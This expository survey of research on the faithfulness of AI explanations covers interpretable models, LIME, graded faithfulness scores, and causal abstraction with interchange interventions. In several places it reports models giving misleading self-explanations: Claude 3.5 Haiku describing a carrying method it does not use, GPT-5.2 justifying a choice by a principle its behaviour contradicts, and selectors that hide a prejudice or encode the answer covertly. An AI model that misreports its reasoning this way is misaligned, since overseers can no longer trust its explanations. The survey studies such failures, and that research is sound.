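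Rudin expects interpretable models to be available for many other tasks, because many different models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well, and a large collection of good models probably includes a simple one. Consistent with this, interpretable models performed just as well as black boxes in a 2018 credit-scoring contest, even though the organisers had asked for black boxes with explanations attached. Rudin therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. The evidence is strongest for tabular data with meaningful variables, such as age or debt. Rudin concedes that it is unclear what "interpretable" should mean for images.

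### Can a simplified explanation be exact, or wrong but useful?

An explanation can leave out details of a model without being wrong about it. For example, "It multiplies *n* by *n* + 1 and halves the result" is exactly true of a program that does this, although it omits how the computer's processor multiplies. Researchers who think of explanations as causal abstractions look for exact but less detailed descriptions of this kind inside neural networks. Rudin's conclusion that explanations must be wrong therefore holds for stand-ins that are simpler because they give different outputs, but not for every possible explanation. Researchers have to find out case by case whether a large network has any exact description short enough to be useful.

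Some philosophers of science agree with Rudin that explanations of black boxes are wrong in places, but deny that this makes them worthless. Scientists often use *idealisations*, which are deliberate falsehoods that make a system easier to understand. For example, the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a given amount of gas, treats the molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. Real molecules do both, but the law is close to the truth under ordinary conditions, and people who learn it understand why a sealed can may burst when it gets hot. A simple formula that matches a network's behaviour near one input, as in the widely used method LIME, might help people understand the network in the same way.

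But not every convenient falsehood helps. *SIDEs* (2024) contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the model limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to five kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This simplification had to be removed because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms and too little to motorways.

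One difference between these cases is whether the falsehood affects the answer people want. The Dutch public wanted to know where the pollution came from, and the simplification distorted that. Similarly, broad age bands would do little harm in a formula for guessing who gets a high COMPAS score, but they can mislead anyone who wants to know whether race affects the score. Engineers also know roughly when the gas law fails, such as at very high pressure, whereas users of a stand-in often don't know where it fails. The idealisation reply therefore works for some explanations and some purposes, but it offers less to people denied a loan, because they want to know the actual reason for the refusal.

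### Models that are interpretable only in name

Rudin writes that inherently interpretable models provide explanations that are faithful to what the models compute. Anyone can confirm this for the three rules by reading them, but it is harder to confirm for a neural network whose designers call it interpretable.

Rudin's own example is a network that identifies birds by comparing them with *prototypes*. During training, it picks out parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. For a new photograph, it calculates how similar each prototype is to some part of the picture, then identifies the species from a weighted sum of these similarities. Users see the matching parts side by side. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are built from, and stresses that the comparisons are the model's real computations rather than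 an explanation added afterwards.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested the best-known of these networks, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* They found that specially crafted noise could make its explanations misleading, and so could the small blemishes left by JPEG compression, which users are far more likely to encounter. The network measures similarity between lists of internal numbers, and two image patches can have similar numbers without looking alike to a person.

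ProtoPNet does add up similarity scores, so its explanation is accurate in a narrow sense. But a person who sees two patches of feathers side by side will assume that they match in colour or pattern, when the network may have matched them on something nobody can see. Readers of the COMPAS rule list know what "age" and "prior offences" refer to, but training determines what counts as "similar" in a prototype network, so researchers have to test whether users understand the word correctly.

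### Language models built to be readable

Rudin's advice is hard to apply to language models, since no short list of rules can write an essay. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, while forcing most of their weights to be zero. Each weight sets how strongly one part of the network affects another, so a zero weight effectively removes a connection and leaves researchers far fewer to trace.

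For a set of simple tasks, Gao and colleagues cut away as much of each sparse model as they could while it still did the task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predict text about equally well. When they removed only the circuit from the sparse model, performance on the task collapsed. The model therefore needed those parts, which is better evidence of faithfulness than matching outputs alone.

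Even a sparse model still needs a separate explanation, though. The researchers had to extract each circuit, and they had to keep more connections to make a circuit more accurate. Rudin described the same trade-off for explanations that stand in for a model, which become more accurate as they get closer to reproducing the whole model.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in a sparse model for computer code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a dense model with about 70 million parameters. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense models. The paper also reports that a large fraction of all parameters in sparse models can be explained, but that figure includes the zeros, which need no explanation. Because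 one weight can play different roles in different circuits, explaining individual weights does not yet explain how the model produces an answer.

According to the paper, sparse models have "some language modeling capability", well below that of the leading chatbots. Rudin's proposed rule applies only when an interpretable model performs equally well, so these results would not yet require anyone to give up a dense language model.

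Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that convert the internal states of one into those of the other. Researchers can then run some layers from each model, and the mixture still predicts text well. A sparse model used this way is again a stand-in, here for the dense model, so Rudin's objection applies to it. It might predict the same text by a different method. But the bridges let researchers compare the two models at every layer, which ProPublica could not do with COMPAS.

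## The view that faithfulness comes in degrees and varies across inputs

Jacovi and Goldberg agree with Rudin that a simplified explanation will misdescribe a model on some inputs, but they would still use such explanations and grade how faithful they are for particular models and inputs.

### Why a yes-or-no standard fails

Jacovi and Goldberg object that researchers conclude an explanation method is unfaithful once someone constructs a case where it fails. They expect this to happen to every method, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. A model can work in far more ways than there are short explanations, so some different processes must share an explanation.

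Suppose one program calls a film review negative whenever it contains "boring", and a second does the same unless the review also contains "superb". For "The movie was boring but visually ok", the explanation "boring" fits both programs. A reader who applies it to "Boring start, superb film" will expect both to answer "negative" and will be wrong about the second. With enough inputs, a tester can find a failure like this for almost any short explanation, so finding one reveals little about how good the explanation is.

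The argument does not fully justify the step from losing information to being wrong. The word "boring" did make the second program reject the first review, and the explanation fails only when someone treats it as a claim about other reviews. But people usually want to apply explanations more widely, for instance to work out what a medical model would have predicted for a slightly older patient, so they need to know which other cases an explanation applies to.

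Jacovi and Goldberg suggest grading faithfulness in two ways. The first is by model and task, since a method might be faithful enough for judging film reviews but not for answering questions. Jain and Wallace found such variation in attention weights, which agreed with other measures of word importance much better on long film reviews than on sports posts. The second is by region of the input space, which could be a group of similar inputs or a single input. A user could then rely on an explanation in the regions where it is faithful, even if the method fails elsewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the exact measures to others.

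### Local fidelity and LIME

One such measure already existed. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour on similar inputs. They required *local fidelity*, meaning that the simple model must match the black box near the input in question, though not necessarily anywhere else. For an input x, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

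L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

Here f is the black box, which outputs the probability of some class, such as "negative review". The candidates for g come from a chosen family of simple models, usually weighted sums. The function πₓ gives more weight to variations closer to x. L measures how badly g matches f on those variations, and Ω measures how complicated g is.

To explain the label on a review, LIME deletes words at random to make many variations, and runs the black box on each. It then calculates

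L = sum over all variations z of πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

D is the distance between the variation and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to infinity if g uses more than K words, which limits the explanation to K words. The weights in the selected g are the feature attribution that the user sees.

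They tried this on a program that sorted internet posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one post, the explanation gave weight to "Posting", a word from the message header that has nothing to do with religion. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the "Atheism" class. The explanation looked absurd but exposed a real fault in the program, as "Tuesday" did in the film-review program.

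LIME can also report how well g fitted the variations, so each explanation gets its own score. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that the fit will sometimes be poor, because a model can behave too irregularly for a weighted sum to match it even close to x. Since L compares only outputs, a good fit is evidence of fidelity, which is itself limited evidence about the process.

### One curve, several correct slopes

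Suppose a model takes one number x between −1 and 1 and outputs f(x) = x². Someone wants to explain it with a straight line, whose slope shows how the output changes as x rises. If every x in the range counts equally, the line with the smallest squared error has the slope

(average of x³) / (average of x²) = 0 / (1/3) = 0.

This best global line is flat, at a height of 1/3. A user who treats slope as importance would conclude that x does not matter, even though the output depends on nothing else. The curve itself has a slope of 2 at x = 1, where a small increase in x raises the output by about twice that amount, and a slope of −2 at x = −1, where a small increase lowers the output. All three slopes are correct within their own scope, because the output has no overall tendency to rise or fall with x over the whole range but has a strong one near each end.

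The slope also depends on how large a neighbourhood the user chooses. A user explaining the model's output at x = 1 would get a slope of 1.9 by fitting a line to the points from 0.9 to 1, a slope of 1 using points from 0 to 1, and a slope of 0 using points from −1 to 1.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular attribution methods, including LIME, all fit a simple model to the black box near an input. The methods differ only in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the mismatch. The paper also proved that if the black box is too complicated for the simple model to match everywhere, an explanation that fits one neighbourhood well must fit some other neighbourhood badly. For example, any straight line differs from x² by at least 1/2 somewhere between −1 and 1. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation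 is futile until someone specifies the neighbourhood.

Users rarely know where a local explanation stops holding. Someone who knows only that a model's slope at x = 1 is 2 cannot tell whether the model is a straight line or a curve, so they cannot predict how it behaves at x = −1. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that common local explanations tell users little about a model unless they can assume that it is simple or that it changes only gradually. This is a difficulty for the graded view because people mostly use these methods when they cannot assume either.

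### Grading the words that a self-explanation mentions

*The Probabilities Also Matter* introduced an early graded measure of faithfulness for the explanations that language models write. It improves on a test that inserts a word into the input and fails the explanation if the word changes the model's answer but the explanation doesn't mention it. A model could always pass that test by repeating the whole input as its explanation. The test also counts a word that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51%, because the top answer changes, but ignores one that moves it from 1% to 49%.

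The replacement, called the correlational counterfactual test, measures how far each inserted word shifts the model's probabilities:

shift = ½ × (sum of the absolute changes in the probability of each answer).

With two possible answers, the shift is 0.02 in the first case and 0.48 in the second. The score is the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the word. It runs from −1 to 1, and a model whose explanations mention words regardless of their effect scores about 0. In one example, the task was to decide whether "The horses are scrawny" followed from a sentence about four horses pulling a carriage. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" produced a shift of 0.7, and the new explanation mentioned the word, as a faithful explanation should.

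The researchers tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model. The old and new scores disagreed most on a set of common-sense questions. The explanations the largest model gave after its answers left out only 24% of the words that had changed an answer, the best result on any of the three tasks. But their correlation was 0.08, the worst of the three, because the explanations were long and repeated most of the inserted words whether they mattered or not. On pairs of sentences like the one about the horses, the explanations left out 29% of the words that had changed an answer and had a correlation of 0.41.

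The correlation is also flawed, because it depends on the proportion of inserted words that change the model's answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) found this when they applied the test to 75 models in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. Take a model that mentions 80% of the words that change its answer and 20% of those that do not. By their formula for a simplified version of the test, it scores 0.60 if half the inserted words change the answer, but only 0.15 if about 1% do, even though its explanations are equally informative in both cases. Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed a score that does not depend on this proportion. They ask a model for explanations of several lengths and measure how well it separates words that change its answer from words that do not. Larger models did better on both this score and the older ones.

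There is some direct evidence that graded tests of faithfulness work better than yes-or-no tests. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* used edited models to create explanations known to be faithful or unfaithful, then compared yes-or-no and graded versions of four tests on four tasks. The graded version identified the faithful explanation more often in all 16 comparisons. Part of that advantage comes from the scoring, since a yes-or-no test often gives both explanations the same result, which counts as a failure. Even the graded tests often did no better than chance.

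### Grading by how well an explanation predicts the model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from a different idea, that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do on related inputs. They had a model answer a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, saw the question and the answer, and had to predict what the first model would say about a similar patient. It did this once with the explanation and once without. The score is

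(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

or the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered. A negative score means that the explanations made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, using five predictors. Six of the seven datasets consisted of records about people, such as patients, employees and bank customers. Each pair from these six described two people from the same dataset who differed in at most two features, which kept the comparisons realistic. The seventh dataset consisted of dilemmas about self-driving cars. Explanations helped for every model, with average scores from 11% to 37%. The last column of the table gives the share of cases they call highly misleading, in which all five predictors were wrong despite having the explanation.

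| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Score | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |

In one highly misleading case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Some cases in the last column are less clear, because some predictors would have been wrong even without the explanation, and models sometimes change their answers at random.

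### Averages, thresholds and the choice of inputs

GPT-5.2 scores higher than Claude Opus 4.5 in this table but also has slightly more explanations that are highly misleading. An average can improve while the worst cases do not, and a good average can include whole areas of failure. Scores averaged 43% on a diabetes dataset but 6% on the self-driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30%. That model scored 34% overall, so anyone who saw only that figure would expect its explanations to help on these moral dilemmas, where they made predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not give enough assurance where safety is critical.

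Some ways of averaging hide failures almost completely. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a score that counts an explanation as a failure only if a change to the input flips the answer and the explanation doesn't mention the change. If 1% of changes flip the answer and the model mentions none of them, it still scores 0.99. The paper therefore also reports how often explanations mention the changes that flipped the answer.

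Jacovi and Goldberg want to be able to call a method "sufficiently faithful" for practical use, but someone has to decide what is sufficient, and no single figure could suit every purpose. A developer looking for common faults might accept explanations that mislead 6% of the time. A lender writing refusal letters might not, because 600 of every 10,000 rejected applicants would get a misleading reason, and accurate letters to the rest would not help them.

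Whoever runs the test can change the result by choosing the inputs. Mayne and colleagues found that one model's score fell steadily as they allowed the second person to differ from the first in more features. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, calculated the same score on factual questions where an added hint, such as a remark that the user liked one of the options, had changed the model's answer. The scores were −8% for one model and −19% for another, although the first was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and different kinds of question. But a developer who reported only ordinary questions would miss an important kind of unfaithfulness, in which something the model should have ignored decides the answer and the explanation leaves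 it out.

### Can an explanation help prediction without describing the process?

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its sums by describing the carrying method. This explanation would get an almost perfect prediction score for faithfulness, although the model did not use that method.

To test whether self-explanations contain something more, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation by a model from another company or family that had given the same answer. GPT-5 models' explanations of themselves scored 35.9%, and the substitutes scored 31.7%. Self-explanations did better in all five model families, which the researchers take as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. But the substitutes achieved about nine-tenths of the gain without any access to the model being explained, so most of the score does not depend on a model reporting on its own workings.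 Some substitutes may still have been true of that model, since two models can reach the same answer for the same reason.

Some of the gain may come from the predictors' weaknesses. When the first model had kept the same answer for both people, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% with it. Better predictors made fewer of these mistakes and gained less than half as much accuracy from explanations.

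Predictors can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that language models often predicted a classifier's outputs by doing the classification themselves. When the researchers hid the category names to prevent this, the best-scoring "explanation" was a dummy that only revealed the hidden names. Mayne and colleagues' design partly guards against both problems, because it shows predictors the model's original answer whether or not they see the explanation, and subtracts the accuracy they reach without the explanation.

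A prediction score is therefore good evidence about whether an explanation helps people predict a model's behavior, but weaker evidence about whether the explanation is faithful. Researchers who look for causal abstractions use a different graded score, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of tested swaps of internal states after which the network and a simpler causal model give the same output.

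## The view that a faithful explanation is a causal abstraction of the network

The carrying method predicts Claude 3.5 Haiku's sums almost perfectly without describing how the model adds. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and their collaborators want a test that would reject such an explanation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats an explanation as a small causal model, a set of variables with rules for how they affect one another. The explanation is faithful if changing one of its variables has the same effect as making the matching change inside the network. In the carrying method, changing the carried digit from 1 to 0 changes the answer from 95 to 85. For the method to be faithful, changing some internal state of Claude 3.5 Haiku would have to have the same effect, but Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of carrying when they traced the sum.

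### True descriptions with less detail

Anyone who has a network's weights has a complete causal account of it, because known formulas compute every number inside it from other numbers. Nobody can understand billions of such steps, so researchers want to know when a shorter account is also true. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues look for explanations at the level of the algorithm, which gives more detail than a list of inputs and outputs but less than a list of neuron values.

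Leaving out detail can improve an explanation. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. "It pecked because the target was crimson" is more detailed than "because the target was red", but it wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) builds on the same idea that explaining something means finding what made the difference and being able to say what would have happened otherwise.

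A causal abstraction can leave out detail by ignoring some neurons, treating a group of neurons as one variable, or treating many different activations as one value, such as "same". If it matches the network perfectly, it is simpler than the network but still exact.

### Swapping states in the hierarchical equality task

The standard example is a task called *hierarchical equality*. The input is four objects, and the correct output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm for it is:

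1. Record whether the first two objects are the same or different.
2. Record whether the last two are the same or different.
3. Output "true" if the two records agree, and "false" otherwise.

For the input A A B C, the records are "first pair same, second pair different", so the output is "false".

A network that does this task perfectly might use this algorithm, or it might keep all four objects separate until the last step. To find out which, a researcher needs a *mapping* between the states of the network and those of the algorithm. The mapping assigns a part of the network, say four neurons, to each record, and a meaning to that part's activations. For example, the first-pair neurons' activations on A A B C count as "same", and their activations on D E F F count as "different".

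The researcher then performs an *interchange intervention*, which replaces part of the network's state on one input with its state on another:

1. Run the network on D E F F and save the activations of the first-pair neurons.
2. Run it on A A B C, but overwrite those neurons with the saved activations.
3. Let the rest of the network run as usual and read the output.

In the algorithm, the same swap changes the first record to "different". The second record, which comes from B and C, is still "different". The two records now agree, so the algorithm outputs "true", and the network should too if it implements the algorithm. Without the swap, both A A B C and D E F F give "false", so the network could not get "true" by copying its answer from either run.

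An exact causal abstraction has to satisfy

τ(network after intervention *i*) = algorithm after intervention ω(*i*)

for every intervention that the mapping covers. Here τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates interventions in the same way. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a small network by hand to satisfy this equation. With three possible shapes as objects, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to pair a base input with a source for one record, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and a source for each of the two records. They checked by computer that the equation held throughout.

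Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*:

IIA = (swaps after which both give the same output) / (swaps tested).

If the network and the algorithm agree after 90 of 100 swaps, the IIA is 0.90. Guessing would give about 0.5 on a true-or-false task, so an IIA of 0.6 would be weak evidence. Testing the process requires swaps between different inputs. Swapping in states from the same input changes nothing, so the IIA would only measure how often the outputs agree, which is fidelity. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that even with swaps between different inputs, IIA compares only the final outputs and doesn't directly check the variables or rules in between.

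### Looking for directions instead of neurons

A researcher who tests only individual neurons can miss a variable that is there. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, demonstrate this with a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1. It has two neurons,

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

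and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8.

The obvious algorithm stores the two inputs and checks that both are 1. If the inputs are 0 and 1, replacing the stored first input with the one from a run on 1 and 1 should change the output to "true". Suppose a researcher guesses that h₁ stores the first input. The value of h₁ is 0.60 in the run on 1 and 1, and h₂ is 0.94 in the run on 0 and 1, so their sum after the swap is only 1.54 and the network still outputs "false".

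The guess fails because each neuron mixes the two inputs, but 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ always equals x₁, and −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ always equals x₂. If the researcher swaps the first combination and leaves the second unchanged, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true". On a graph with one axis for each neuron, the first combination is a direction 20 degrees from the h₁ axis.

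*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds such directions automatically. The researcher keeps the network and the algorithm fixed, performs many swaps along initial directions, and gradually rotates the directions so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's more often. In a large network, it may take several directions to represent one variable.

On networks trained to do hierarchical equality, DAS found mappings with an IIA of up to 1.00 for the two-record algorithm, while the best mapping to groups of individual neurons reached 0.73. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tried an algorithm that stores only the first object and leaves all comparisons to the last step. Its IIA never exceeded 0.55, so DAS did not make every algorithm fit.

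A perfect score can still mislead people about what a state contains. The same researchers studied a version of BERT, an older language model, that predicts whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a state with an IIA of 1.00 for whether the first word implies the second. But a second search split this state almost perfectly into separate records of the two words. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the first test could not show whether BERT had already computed the relation. Trying the same split on the equality network's record of the first pair gave an IIA of about 0.5, which suggests that this network did store "same" or "different".

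### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used DAS to study how Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier research found that language models represent the months in a circle, so the model might count six places around it. Or it might treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

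They first looked for the states that hold the starting month and the number of months to add. For example, they took the month from "six months after October" and swapped it into "two months after April", which should make the model answer "December". Just before one step in layer 18, such swaps worked more than 95% of the time. Right after it, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and a state for the answer appeared with an IIA of 100%. The model seems to combine the two inputs at that step, but this fits both hypotheses.

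To separate the hypotheses, the researchers swapped states between month questions and ordinary sums. A state from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" to month questions, as the addition hypothesis predicts. Swaps of this kind produced the predicted month about as often as the model answers comparable questions correctly without intervention. The addition hypothesis also predicts that a state from the August question will make the model answer a sum with 14. Swaps in this direction gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. States for 3 and 15 also produced different numbers, although both totals mean March and would have the same position on a circle of 12 months.

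Addition explains these results better than counting around a circle, but not completely, because a substantial minority of the swaps into sums failed. It also helps explain some of the model's mistakes on month questions, where the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month. For questions that the model got wrong, such as the one about twenty months after October, the swap still revealed the correct total (here 30) in 63% of interventions.

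### Making sense of a partial match

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that if 70% of swaps succeed, the explanation could be mostly right or completely misleading. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers. The numbers were still separate in the first four layers, and the model had the complete sum by layer 11. In the layers between, no single description, such as "it has added the first two numbers but not the third", fitted every input. The researchers therefore combined several small causal models, each covering the inputs on which it worked.

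A researcher can always get an IIA of 100% with a *trivial* explanation, one that makes no claim about the steps between input and answer. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also report the share of inputs that have a non-trivial explanation. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, no single explanation covered more than about half the inputs at an IIA of 100%, while one combination of explanations covered 75% and another 88%. When they required an IIA of only 80%, every explanation covered all the inputs, so coverage could not be used to compare them.

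The perfect scores are less impressive than they sound, because the method chooses inputs by checking which swaps succeed. Predicting where an explanation will work would be more convincing. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) test whether this is possible in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, and look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. They then train a classifier to recognise new inputs that belong in the group.

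They applied this to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which read ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The candidate explanation was that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of all pairs of inputs had a link. The group that fitted the explanation consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements or the last one. A classifier using the model's internal features picked out new inputs on which the IIA was 98%. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) had reported the same weakness in the middle of the list and proposes that models also use other methods, such as looking for the statement that contains a word from the question.

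A high IIA within a group can also be very weak evidence. Li and colleagues looked for the state in which Llama-3.1-8B stores the language of a city. The IIA was 14.3% overall but about 98% within groups made up mostly of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. A swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so a state with no effect on the answer would also produce a high IIA. They rightly treat this result as a failure to find a general representation of language. The result for Gemma is stronger, because a swap between the first statement and the last should change the answer.

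Chance also affects any score that comes from a sample of swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to attach a margin of error. If a researcher decides in advance to test *n* swaps, then with 95% confidence the true IIA is within

√(ln(40) / 2*n*)

of the measured value. For 90 matches in 100 swaps, the margin is 0.14, so the true IIA could be as low as 0.76. An exact calculation for results that can only be right or wrong gives a narrower range, from about 0.82 to 0.95.

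Both calculations fail if the researcher watches the results come in and stops when they look good. Asiaee's simplest correction widens the margin to 0.26, so the true IIA could be as low as 0.64. A more efficient correction accounts for how much the results vary. In one test on a simplified version of a network that reads handwritten digits, it needed 64 swaps to establish an IIA of at least 90%, while the simplest correction needed 1,141.

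### What the analyst still has to choose

Researchers have to think of an algorithm before they can test it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because researchers choose the algorithm first and then search the network for its variables. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested four algorithms on Alpaca, a language model instructed to say "yes" only if a price lay between two limits. All four always give the correct answer, so comparing their outputs could not distinguish them.

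| Algorithm | What it stores | Best IIA | IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One limit | whether the price is above the lower limit | at least 0.85 | about 0.50 |
| Both limits | whether the price is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | at least 0.85 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | the point halfway between the limits | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |
| Interval | the two limits as a single unit | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |

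Alpaca was right 85% of the time, so the first two algorithms did about as well as one could expect. They are compatible, since the first leaves out a detail of the second. But the researchers could only rank the four algorithms they had thought of. A low score is also ambiguous, because the search may have missed the right directions.

Li and colleagues' method can help improve a poor initial explanation. They trained GPT-2 small on a task of the form "(P and Q) or R" and began with an explanation that contained only the final answer. Its IIA at one point in the network was about 0.78. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "P and Q" was true, which suggested adding "P and Q" as a variable. Repeating the process recovered the whole formula and ruled out "(P or R) and (Q or R)", which always gives the same answer as the original. The researchers still had to supply the task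 and the starting explanation.

The analyst also decides which mappings to allow. DAS allows only directions, which are weighted sums of neurons. This limit matters because, under mild conditions, an unrestricted search can match any algorithm to any network, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves.

Finally, an IIA applies only to the inputs and swaps that the researcher tested. Asiaee simplified the digit-reading network by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each swap replaced about a tenth of those units, the best simplified version agreed with the original 99% of the time. When each swap replaced about half, agreement fell to 69%. Both figures are good estimates for their own kind of swap, so margins of error can't be used to decide which one matters. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues leave that decision to the user, who may need a perfectly faithful explanation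 for some inputs, for safety reasons, and a much less faithful one for others.

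## The view that explanations must also make sense to people

A causal abstraction can match a network exactly and still mislead its readers. Interchange interventions compare the explanation with the network but do not test how readers interpret it. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued for keeping human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, but in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* they argued that a faithful explanation can still be useless. When someone underlines part of a document, readers assume a purpose, such as summarising the text or supporting a conclusion. They assume the same when a program highlights words, though the program may have chosen them in a very different way.

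### How a faithful highlight can mislead

The argument concerns two-part classifiers, in which a *selector* picks some words and a *predictor* answers from those words alone, as in Ju and colleagues' synonym experiment. Researchers usually accept the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor receives nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg describe three problems with this.

One is the *Trojan explanation*, in which the highlight carries information in a way that readers don't expect. A selector might mark words near the start of a review if it classifies the review as positive and words near the end if it classifies it as negative. The predictor could then get the answer from the highlight's position without using the words. To test for such signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier on only the positions the selector had marked. For three models that sorted news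 stories into four topics, this classifier was right 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors use the pattern. The pattern could also appear when the selector isn't encoding the answer, for instance if sports reports tend to put the important words first.

In the second case, the *dominant selector*, the selector makes the decision and then passes on words that lead the predictor to the same answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The developers have trained the selector to highlight the kind of words that people mark as reasons. The model wrongly classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", and would have classified it as positive if the film had been about Hawaii. But people avoid giving a country's name as their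 reason, so the selector highlights "disappointed", which makes the model's prejudice look like an innocent mistake.

The third problem is lower accuracy. On long film reviews, three models of this type made 13% to 22% more errors than similar models that read the whole text. Readers wouldn't expect the extra errors, because people can underline their reasons without making worse decisions.

The Iran example is arguably an unfaithful explanation. Highlighting "disappointed" correctly shows what the predictor saw, but it misstates why the whole program called the review negative. The highlight is faithful only by a standard that covers half the program. Still, the example shows that a highlighted word is neither true nor false until someone specifies what the highlighting means, and that readers will supply a meaning if the designer doesn't.

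### Aligned faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose *aligned faithfulness*, which requires that an explanation accurately describe the causes of the model's decision and that the model behave as readers infer from the explanation. What readers infer depends on the task and on how they use the explanation. They might take a highlight as a summary containing everything the model needed for its decision, or as evidence for a decision the model had already made. Training a selector and predictor together does not guarantee that either reading is correct, because the selector may make a hidden decision before choosing the words, while the predictor still has to decide from those words.

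Their alternative is to *predict, select and verify*. The predictor answers from the full text. The selector then highlights some of the words, and the predictor must give the same answer from those words alone. Readers can then safely treat the highlight as evidence, though not as a complete list of reasons. The model loses no accuracy, since its decision comes from the full text.

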